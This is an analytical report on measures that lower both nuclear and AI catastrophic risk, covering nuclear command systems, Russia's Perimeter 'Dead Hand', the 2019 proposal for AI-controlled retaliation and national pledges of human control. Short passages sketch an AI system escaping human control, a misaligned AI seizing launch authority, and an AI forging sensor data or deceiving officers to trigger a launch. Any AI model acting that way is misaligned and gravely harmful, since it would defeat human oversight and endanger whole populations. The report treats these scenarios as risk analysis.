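# Interventions that reduce both nuclear and AI catastrophic risk

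## How one measure could reduce two risks

A dual-purpose measure is an agreement, practice or piece of equipment that lowers the risk of both nuclear catastrophe and catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Candidates include crisis hotlines between capitals, limits on the automation of nuclear launch, and emergency foods that people could produce without sunlight. The term is unrelated to "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

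Governments and researchers devised several of these measures to prevent nuclear war, before modern AI existed. Supporters now argue that the measures also reduce AI risk. This is clearly true of some. For others, the AI benefit is small, and supporters make the claim mostly to bring old work to a new audience. Distinguishing between the two requires some background on both risks and on how a nuclear launch happens.

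### What counts as a catastrophe

Here, a nuclear catastrophe means the explosion of nuclear weapons in war, whether deliberate or mistaken, with deaths at least on the scale of a destroyed city. This excludes reactor accidents. Hiroshima marks the lower end. One American bomber destroyed it with one weapon in August 1945, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo that March had taken more than 300 bombers, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). At the upper end, thousands of warheads would explode, and smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and cause famine in countries that no missile had hit.

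An AI catastrophe is mass death, or a lasting loss of human control, that AI causes. It comes in four kinds:

- Misuse, in which people do great harm with AI as their tool. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the example of AI-aided design of new pathogens to which humans have no effective defences.
- Loss of control over AI systems, in which people can no longer correct or stop what the systems do. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, quotes leading technologists who warned in July that the automation of AI research might be close, and that AI development could then outrun human understanding and control.
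- AI-driven escalation of war, in which AI speeds up or misdirects a conflict until it reaches a level that no government intended.
- AI-caused failure of infrastructure, such as a collapse of power or water supply that lasts long enough to kill on a large scale.

Experts understand nuclear catastrophe far better than AI catastrophe. The Federation's report grew out of a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from AI and nuclear policy. Participants described the catastrophic risks of nuclear use as certain and comparatively well understood, and AI risks as uncertain, fast-changing and spread across military and civilian life. Estimates of how a measure affects AI risk will therefore be rougher than estimates of how it affects nuclear risk, which are already rough.

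Of the four kinds, AI-driven escalation is the most directly connected to nuclear weapons. If an AI error or an AI-made deception sets off a nuclear war, that war is both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe. A chain of events that belongs to both risks is a shared pathway. But an engineered pandemic or a runaway AI system could do its damage without any use of nuclear weapons, so a measure can close every shared pathway and still leave most of the AI danger in place.

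### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and had allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). The inspections ended well before the treaty expired, because the pandemic halted them in 2020 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further in 2022. President Putin offered to keep to the central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but President Trump turned him down, as Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, recounts in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).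 In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft text down to the treaty's most basic principles.

There are also now three large nuclear powers, up from two during the Cold War. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the United States, Russia and China nuclear "peers" and doubts that the old two-sided model of arms control can be adapted to fit them. China's arsenal is growing but is still much smaller than the other two. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each and together hold about 83 per cent of the world's stockpile, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. The most widely cited count comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).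 Its chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, about 130 more than in January 2025, and 4,012 were with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

On 19 November the three presidents met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps toward limits on arsenals. The declaration's four points, published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *Full text* (2026), do not mention AI. The Russian daily Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026) reports that a day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no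 grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, whether with Washington alone or with Beijing as well.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, while Beijing has far fewer with Moscow and barely any with Washington. Many of these are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as advance notice of a missile test, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. With treaties out of reach, such steps matter more. Perry World House argues that worry about AI has created momentum for cooperation, and that nuclear risk reduction could benefit from it. If that is right, concern about AI might help nuclear risk reduction as much as nuclear risk reduction helps with AI.

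### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack, decide how to respond and transmit nuclear orders. Most of the pathways shared by the two risks involve NC3. In a paper for the Federation's meeting, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes how AI could be used throughout the American system. That system works roughly as follows.

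1. Sensors. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch, and radars track whatever is in flight. Computers already process much of this data, and AI could compare a new signal with records of earlier launches.
2. Assessment. Officers judge whether the signal is an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault. AI could add intelligence about the readiness of the other side's forces or the movements of its patrols.
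3. Leader. Advisers brief the president, who has a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. AI could enter by degrees: a digital copy of the binder, then a search tool that works out what the president is trying to ask, then a system that recommends a course of action.
4. Order. Staff send the decision as an Emergency Action Message, by landline or radio. AI could find a working route through a damaged network.
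5. Launch crew. Crews check that the order is authentic and carry it out. AI could reassign missiles to new targets as others fail. At the far extreme, software would take the place of the leader and launch without any human decision.

Planners also support this chain by preparing targets and options in advance, and maintenance staff by keeping the weapons and radios working. Long rates AI in maintenance and logistics as low in risk, and in planning as somewhat more mixed. He rates an AI adviser to the president as high in risk, and an AI free to redesign an attack already under way as higher still. "AI in nuclear weapons" is too broad a category to judge as a whole, because it covers both programs that predict when a pump will fail and programs that tell a president to fire.

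Experts disagree about how risky it would be to use AI in early warning. Long thinks the danger of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of a false alarm from the partly automated system already in use. Participants in the same meeting worried that using AI to merge data from warning sites might make an accidental error more likely. Both views are informed judgments made without measured error rates.

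People can also lose influence over a launch decision while remaining formally part of it. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, and notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. He also fears that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits the less obvious peaceful ones. A person would still authorise the launch in these cases, so a pledge to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a weapon system cannot act until a person has chosen and authorised the action, offers less protection than it first seems to.

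Time pressure makes all of this worse. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed, so the first three steps have to fit into minutes. One panelist at the Federation's meeting argued that delay itself calms a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels move slowly and leave room for restraint. Military buyers of AI, however, usually want to decide faster than the adversary.

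Some dangers start outside NC3. AI might locate submarines or mobile missiles that a country counts on keeping hidden, and a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. A ban on launch software would not reduce this risk.

### Four routes to a double benefit

The most direct way for one measure to reduce both risks is to block a pathway they share. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers inside command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. If a firebreak worked, it would prevent a nuclear war that AI would otherwise have caused, so it would reduce AI risk as well as nuclear risk. Both reductions would come from preventing the same war, however. The firebreak would not reduce other AI risks, such as those involving pathogens or an AI system that escapes control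 in a civilian data centre.

A measure can also reduce the hostility between great powers that contributes to both risks. Governments that expect the worst of each other are quicker to read an ambiguous radar track as an attack. They are also quicker to field AI before anyone has tested it properly, and Panda lists arms-race motives among the pressures that lead organisations to cut corners on certification. The Bulletin argues more broadly that winner-takes-all competition is eroding the cooperation needed to control both dangers. It recommends, for example, regular talks among Washington, Moscow and Beijing on AI in their armed forces. Calmer relations could help against all four kinds of AI catastrophe. But talks may fail to reduce hostility, or reduced hostility may fail to change what governments and companies do. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have had a formal dialogue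 since 2010, and Kimball can find no tangible result from it on arms control or disarmament.

Tools and skills from the nuclear field may carry over to AI. The United States vets people who work with its nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program, and Panda considers the principle sound for those who run AI in sensitive settings, despite lapses in the nuclear programme. The two benefits are separate in this case, because better vetting of AI staff could prevent harm that has nothing to do with nuclear war. But nuclear methods do not always suit AI, and Panda warns against treating computing power as the new uranium. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can largely specify in advance how much of either is a significant quantity. Nobody can set such a threshold for computing power, because data, training methods and system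 design also determine what an AI system can do. States have also always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private companies make, distribute and use most of the world's AI hardware.

Finally, a measure can limit damage whatever the cause. Specialists call this right-of-boom work, meaning that it takes effect after a catastrophe has begun. A country that can produce food at scale without sunlight or foreign trade could feed its people after a nuclear war, and the same preparation might help if an AI-caused failure cut off power, fuel and fertiliser. Its usefulness still depends on the kind of damage, and food supplies would not restore human control over AI if people lost it permanently.

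### Three questions and eight cases

Judging whether a measure actually reduces both nuclear and AI risk requires knowing how it affects each one and how strong the evidence is for each effect.

A measure can reduce one risk while increasing the other, so its effects on nuclear risk and AI risk need to be assessed separately. Long observes that AI able to reassign missiles during an attack might let a state keep fewer nuclear weapons. The same AI would have a dangerous amount of freedom over their use, but a reader who looked only at the size of the arsenal would see progress.

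Supporters of a measure can test whether it reduces AI risk by describing an event in which AI does catastrophic harm and showing where the measure would prevent or lessen that harm. The benefit is real, though perhaps small, if they can do this, and nominal if they can only say that nuclear weapons and AI are both dangerous technologies that need cooperation. Adding the effects on nuclear and AI risk together can count the same benefit twice, because a nuclear war triggered by AI belongs to both totals.

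Evidence is scarce for both risks because nobody can observe the wars that did not happen. The United States and Russia staff nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, American officials used them on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that the heightened American defensive posture was not aimed at Russia. This is good evidence that the channel worked in a crisis, but it is weak evidence that the channel prevented a war and no evidence about AI.

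This report uses eight measures, some in force and others only proposed, to test the four routes. A few could fit more than one route, so the table gives the one each measure depends on most.

| Measure | Route it tests | What the AI benefit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to automate nuclear retaliation | Blocks a shared pathway | Whether any state would otherwise hand the decision to AI |
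| Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch | Blocks a shared pathway | Whether a pledge changes how states build and use NC3 |
| Ending launch on warning | Blocks a shared pathway | Whether people would use the extra time to catch an AI error |
| Crisis hotlines | Reuses tools and skills | Whether governments would pick up the line over an AI incident |
| US–China dialogues on nuclear weapons and AI | Lowers great-power hostility | Whether talks alter what either side does with AI |
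| Nuclear verification methods for AI agreements | Reuses tools and skills | Whether inspectors can check computing as they check uranium |
| Resilient food and backup infrastructure | Limits damage whatever the cause | Whether the survivors of an AI catastrophe could still use them |
| Government institutions for all catastrophic risks | Limits damage whatever the cause | Whether one office can do both jobs well |

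## Automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and proposals for an AI version

Perimeter, usually called Dead Hand in the West, is a system for sending launch orders to nuclear missiles after an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut its normal communications. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985, and Russia still operates it. It runs on fixed rules and, as far as outsiders know, contains no AI. But it is the closest precedent for letting AI control nuclear retaliation, which two American analysts suggested in 2019.

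### The fear of decapitation

A decapitating strike kills a country's leaders before they can order a response. The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about one. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that from the early 1970s Soviet forces mainly planned to absorb an attack and then fire back. Such a plan fails, however many missiles remain, if nobody with authority survives to give the order or no communication link survives to carry it.

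Soviet engineers devised Perimeter during the 1970s, according to Bruce Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), an early public account that drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Colonel Valery Yarynich of the Strategic Rocket Forces later had the job of perfecting the design, which West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as troubled and "partially automatic".

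The United States had the same problem and relied more on people to solve it. Blair reports that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They had their own dangers, but they show that a state can prepare for the death of its leaders without automating the decision to retaliate.

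### From activation to launch

The most detailed description of Perimeter comes from the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich at length and published his account in the magazine Wired in 2009. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* both quote its central passage. Together with Blair's and Podvig's accounts, it gives this sequence:

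1. Activation. The system lies mostly dormant until the leadership switches it on. Blair describes a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff, the top military command, otherwise keeps to itself. Podvig calls this step the preliminary command.
2. Detection. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. Loss of contact. If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment tests the links to the General Staff. If the links work, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because surviving officials can give the order themselves.
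4. Duty crew. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. Thompson suggested that this might be a minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old junior officer.
5. Command rockets. The order to retaliate launches special rockets that carry radio equipment. They fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the launch order. Surviving missiles in silos then fire without any action by their own crews.

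The Soviet military rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an unremarkable test. Blair's sources later explained that the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, and that it had relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 long-range missile, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. This is good evidence that the radio relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the sensors or how much choice the crew would have had.

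The accounts differ on when officials would activate the system. Thompson writes that a senior official would switch it on during a crisis. Podvig writes that the leadership would normally issue the preliminary command only after early-warning sensors had detected incoming missiles. This affects safety because a system left on through a weeks-long crisis has far longer to go wrong than one active for half an hour.

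### Whether Perimeter was ever fully automatic

Former officers and historians agree that Perimeter automated a great deal, but they disagree about whether the people in the bunker had to act at all. Blair's informants told him that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest ran by itself. The historian David Hoffman wrote in *The Dead Hand* that the system became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given its order.

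The strongest evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated is a 1985 Communist Party document, which Podvig discussed on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter already worked that way. Designers had considered letting the command rockets launch by themselves unless a stop order arrived within a set time. They gave up the idea because they might be unable to halt the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

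Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter had no automatic response. He now writes that the Soviet system could in principle have run automatically once the preliminary command had gone out, although the military did not operate it that way. He was responding to Viktor Khalin, a retired major-general who helped upgrade one of Russia's command bunkers. Khalin has written that the modernised system can work in both an "automated" mode, in which a person still completes the sequence, and an "automatic" mode, in which nobody does. He is well placed to know what the equipment can do, but which mode Russia would use in a war remains a guess.

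Russian officials have confirmed that the system exists but have not called it automatic. General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the missile forces, said in a 2011 interview that it was on combat duty, and described its rockets as a way to get an order to launchers that other links could not reach (quoted in Adevărul, *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*). In 2020 President Putin told military leaders that an "absolutely secure" command post for the nuclear forces was nearly complete (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine*, 2026).

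That command post appears to be Object 1335, a bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and its partners studied more than two million Russian procurement documents and found that the military had greatly expanded the site between 2018 and 2024. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) treats this as the revival of a dormant system. Podvig accepts the evidence of construction but argues that Russia never switched the system off. He also considers such bunkers a normal part of nuclear command. The documents record steel, cement and cable, so they are poor evidence about whether software or an officer would make the final decision.

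Politicians also use the system's reputation as a threat. In summer 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump on Telegram how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to what he called appropriate areas, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*.

### The American proposal of 2019

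In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), published in the defence journal War on the Rocks, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need an AI-based automated system of its own. Their argument starts with shrinking flight times. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States in the 1950s. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched ones to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with even less notice, because radar may not detect them.

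Deterrence, in their view, requires an adversary to believe that it cannot stop the United States from retaliating. If a president no longer has time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order, that belief weakens and a surprise attack becomes more tempting. They discuss three ways out that do not involve AI:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It would then have to accept many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before responding.
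- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. The authors call this antithetical to American values, though possibly better than national destruction.
- It could place fast or stealthy weapons near its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. This fails if one nuclear power refuses to take part.

The fourth option is AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and AI would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

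The news report *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the idea as giving AI control of the launch button, but the original article is more tentative. It concedes that AI has failed in numerous ways, and that nuclear war offers no equivalent of the millions of practice games from which a machine can learn to play Go. It expects AI to help most with detecting an attack and matching it to a planned option, but says that even there AI may relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". Its main stated concern is that American planning ignores shrinking decision time, and it does not insist on one solution.

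### Objections to the proposal

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in the same journal a month later with *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), which disputed both the problem and the solution. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile on a long route, so it gives leaders more time to respond. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens coasts but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a serious danger, but the United States has lived with it for decades.

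He objects that the software might not have the complete, reliable data available in Go, where both players can see every stone. Before a war, an adversary has good reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting begins it may destroy the sensors and the networks behind them. The software would then have to interpret missing and false data when a mistake would do the most harm. Its designers could make it more tolerant of missing or odd data, but the more readily it dismissed such signals, the less useful it would be against the surprise attack it was meant to answer.

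O'Brien also listed cheaper ways to keep a president in command, such as mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Missile submarines could carry sealed instructions for use if the government no longer existed. None of these requires software to judge whether an attack is real. His case against the claim that decision time is shrinking is strong for Avangard and Poseidon, but a stealthy missile launched close to Washington could still leave a president very little time. Even then, the submarines at sea would survive, so retaliation would not depend on a decision within six minutes.

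More recent American writing on AI in nuclear planning has not proposed automatic launch. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wants the Pentagon to use AI to estimate how China would react to different American strikes. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), he imagines a model that gives a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. But he writes that responsible nuclear powers cannot hand a computer the decision to use the weapons. He cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts. That result cannot predict how a purpose-built launch system would behave, but it gives no support to the idea that AI would be more cautious than people.

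In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, reported that he had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* described AI in American nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" to other military uses, such as intelligence analysis and planning. An AI dead hand is therefore a future possibility, which Shanahan expects to become more likely if states don't agree on limits.

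### Whether guaranteed retaliation calms a crisis

Defenders of Perimeter have a better argument than speed, which is that it gives leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A leader who fires at once risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, while one who waits risks losing the ability to retaliate if the attack is real. A guaranteed second strike removes most of the risk of waiting but none of the risk of firing, so waiting becomes the better choice even when the leader thinks the attack is probably real.

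Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said that the Soviet Union built Perimeter for this reason. According to the Wired passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads" who might otherwise urge an early launch. On this account, the Soviet Union was partly deterring itself. The logic is sound, but the evidence is testimony about what the designers intended, and it does not show that any Soviet leader ever waited because Perimeter existed.

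The argument also gives only limited support for full automation. Confidence that retaliation will follow calms the leader, and reserve command posts, hidden submarines and officers with delegated authority can all provide that confidence. Removing the crew from the bunker adds only the certainty that nobody will refuse to fire. That certainty has some deterrent value, because an adversary might conceivably gamble on a refusal, but removing a crew that can refuse also removes the last protection against a mistake.

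The argument supports the 2019 proposal even less. Perimeter helps leaders to wait because it responds to nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a radar track. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to an incoming threat before anything had exploded. It would automate launch on warning and remove the waiting that made Perimeter defensible. An AI system could instead wait for explosions, as Perimeter does, but detecting explosions and lost communications does not require AI, so there would be little reason to include it.

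### How one error could start a war

A system that guarantees retaliation is only as safe as its test for an attack. Perimeter's designers tried to make that test strict by requiring several conditions at once. This greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken launch if the false signals that could satisfy each condition occur independently. For example, if a false explosion reading and a dead line to the General Staff each had a one in a thousand chance of occurring during a crisis (invented figures), the chance of both would be one in a million.

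But a single event could meet both conditions. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb in Moscow would produce genuine sensor readings and could cut off the General Staff at the same time, even though no state had attacked. The chance of a wrongful launch would then be close to the chance of that one event. An officer in the bunker might wonder why only one bomb had gone off, but an automatic system would account for this only if its designers had thought of it.

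People have caught an error of this kind before. Yarynich wrote that the command centre of the Soviet missile forces once issued a preliminary command by mistake. As Podvig retells it, the missile divisions recognised the mistake, except for one that followed the procedure and raised its readiness. This is a single case, known from one officer's book.

Podvig argues that if a crew's instructions are to turn a key when a red light comes on, it makes little difference whether a human or a machine performs this last step. He is more worried about automation earlier in the process, when computers assess early-warning data and the Russian leadership issues the preliminary command. His argument weakens the case for a ban that covers only the final launch. It also suggests that, to be a real safeguard, a human crew would need information from outside the system and permission to disbelieve what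 the system reports.

AI would make errors harder to foresee, because a trained model's behaviour is harder to specify in advance than a fixed-rule system's. Engineers can list the conditions under which a fixed-rule system will fire, even if they misjudge how often those conditions will arise. Shanahan warns that when several models feed into one another, a small mistake in one can grow as it passes through the rest, and that adversaries could deliberately introduce such mistakes. No exercise can reproduce a real nuclear crisis closely enough to rule out such mistakes.

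### Secrecy and deterrence

A retaliation system can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Stanley Kubrick built the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) around this point, and Soviet officials understood it too. Belyakov's 1985 note specified that the leadership should activate the automated system "with a notification to the adversary".

The Soviet Union nonetheless kept Perimeter secret. Blair published his account in 1993, eight years after the system entered service and almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. When Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied that he hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Lowther and McGiffin write that Washington did eventually learn of the system, and used its nuclear doctrine to signal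 that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, knowledge of Perimeter may have done some good, but until Washington learned of it, Moscow bore the risk of accidents without deterring anyone abroad. Secrecy didn't reduce the system's calming effect on Soviet leaders, which depended only on what they knew.

Announcing an AI version would not fully solve the problem. A rival could not inspect the software, so it would have to guess whether the system worked, what would trigger it and whether it was switched on, and might prepare for the worst. Shanahan warns that even the perception of a state reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. Publishing the trigger conditions would make deterrence clearer but would also help anyone who wanted to set the system off.

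### The effect of giving up automated retaliation

For nuclear risk, the main benefit is that a false reading could not lead to a launch unless someone chose to act on it. Russia would have to rule out the automatic mode that Khalin describes. The immediate reduction in risk is probably small, because the system is dormant in normal times and other errors could enter earlier, through the warning data. The United States would have to refrain from building such a system, which the Pentagon has shown no sign of wanting.

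Removing the automatic decision to retaliate from Perimeter could backfire if the state also dismantled the system's command rockets and reserve bunkers. Its leaders would then be less sure they could retaliate, and so more inclined to launch on warning of an attack. The measure should therefore remove only the automatic decision and leave the rockets and bunkers in place.

Some of the benefit for AI risk overlaps with the nuclear benefit, since a war that an AI dead hand started by mistake would count toward both risks. The rest concerns control over AI. An AI system with launch authority would already hold the most destructive power that a state possesses. If its goals differed from those its designers intended, or if a hostile AI system took control of it, no further safeguard would prevent a launch. An automatic Perimeter, which would follow fixed rules, would be vulnerable in a different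 way. Once the leadership had activated it, an outside AI system could trigger a launch by forging the explosion readings and cutting the lines to the General Staff, without breaking into the launch equipment.

Without automatic launch, an AI system would have to deceive people to cause a launch, and it might succeed. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fabricated video of leaders and tailored disinformation to corrupt military judgment. Keeping a person in the bunker does not prevent this, but several officers in different places, with separate sources of information, are harder to fool than one fixed rule. If the officers have only the system's red light to go by, they offer little more protection than automatic launch would.

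## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted that people should control nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none by Israel or North Korea. The seven have no treaty on the subject and no agreed definition of human control. Some statements cover only the final decision, while others also cover the information leaders receive beforehand, where AI is more likely to be used.

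Several governments use the phrase "human in the loop", which the US Department of Defense defined for weapons in 2012. It differs from a human "on the loop", where the weapon can act by itself and the person can only step in to stop it. These definitions suit an armed drone better than software that briefs a president, because the software does not attack anything.

### Statements from 2021 to 2026

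In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times".

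Britain, France and the United States went into more detail that August in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In October the Biden administration made nearly the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, pledging to keep a person in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

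In 2023 the State Department drafted a declaration on responsible military AI for other countries to join. The draft contained the same language on nuclear weapons, but the published version does not, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

In May 2024, Paul Dean of the US State Department publicly invited China and Russia to make the promise too, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is the White House's, and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

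The US Congress put a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The promise has therefore survived a change of government, even though this administration has otherwise resisted international limits on AI.

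Russia reported to the same conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial machine translation). But in December 2024 it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

China has made broader statements since Lima. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control called for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. A defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, repeated the call for human control while criticising American military use of AI, as TRT World reported in *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

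India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN meeting that India supports the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (quoted in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, News India Times, 2026). Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

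### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution's central demand, quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, is that states maintain "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution does not bind governments.

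The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS, 2026). No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although seven of the nine accept the principle.

Opposition to outside supervision explains at least some of this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation attacked a companion resolution on military AI in general as a step toward "a global governance regime." The association considers the American vote on NC3 consistent with that outlook. Resolution 80/23 also asks for more than most national pledges because it covers the whole command system and calls for published doctrine. The vote is therefore poor evidence that any of these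 governments wants AI to launch weapons, though it does show that they prefer pledges they have worded themselves.

### Two accounts of the Trump–Xi meeting

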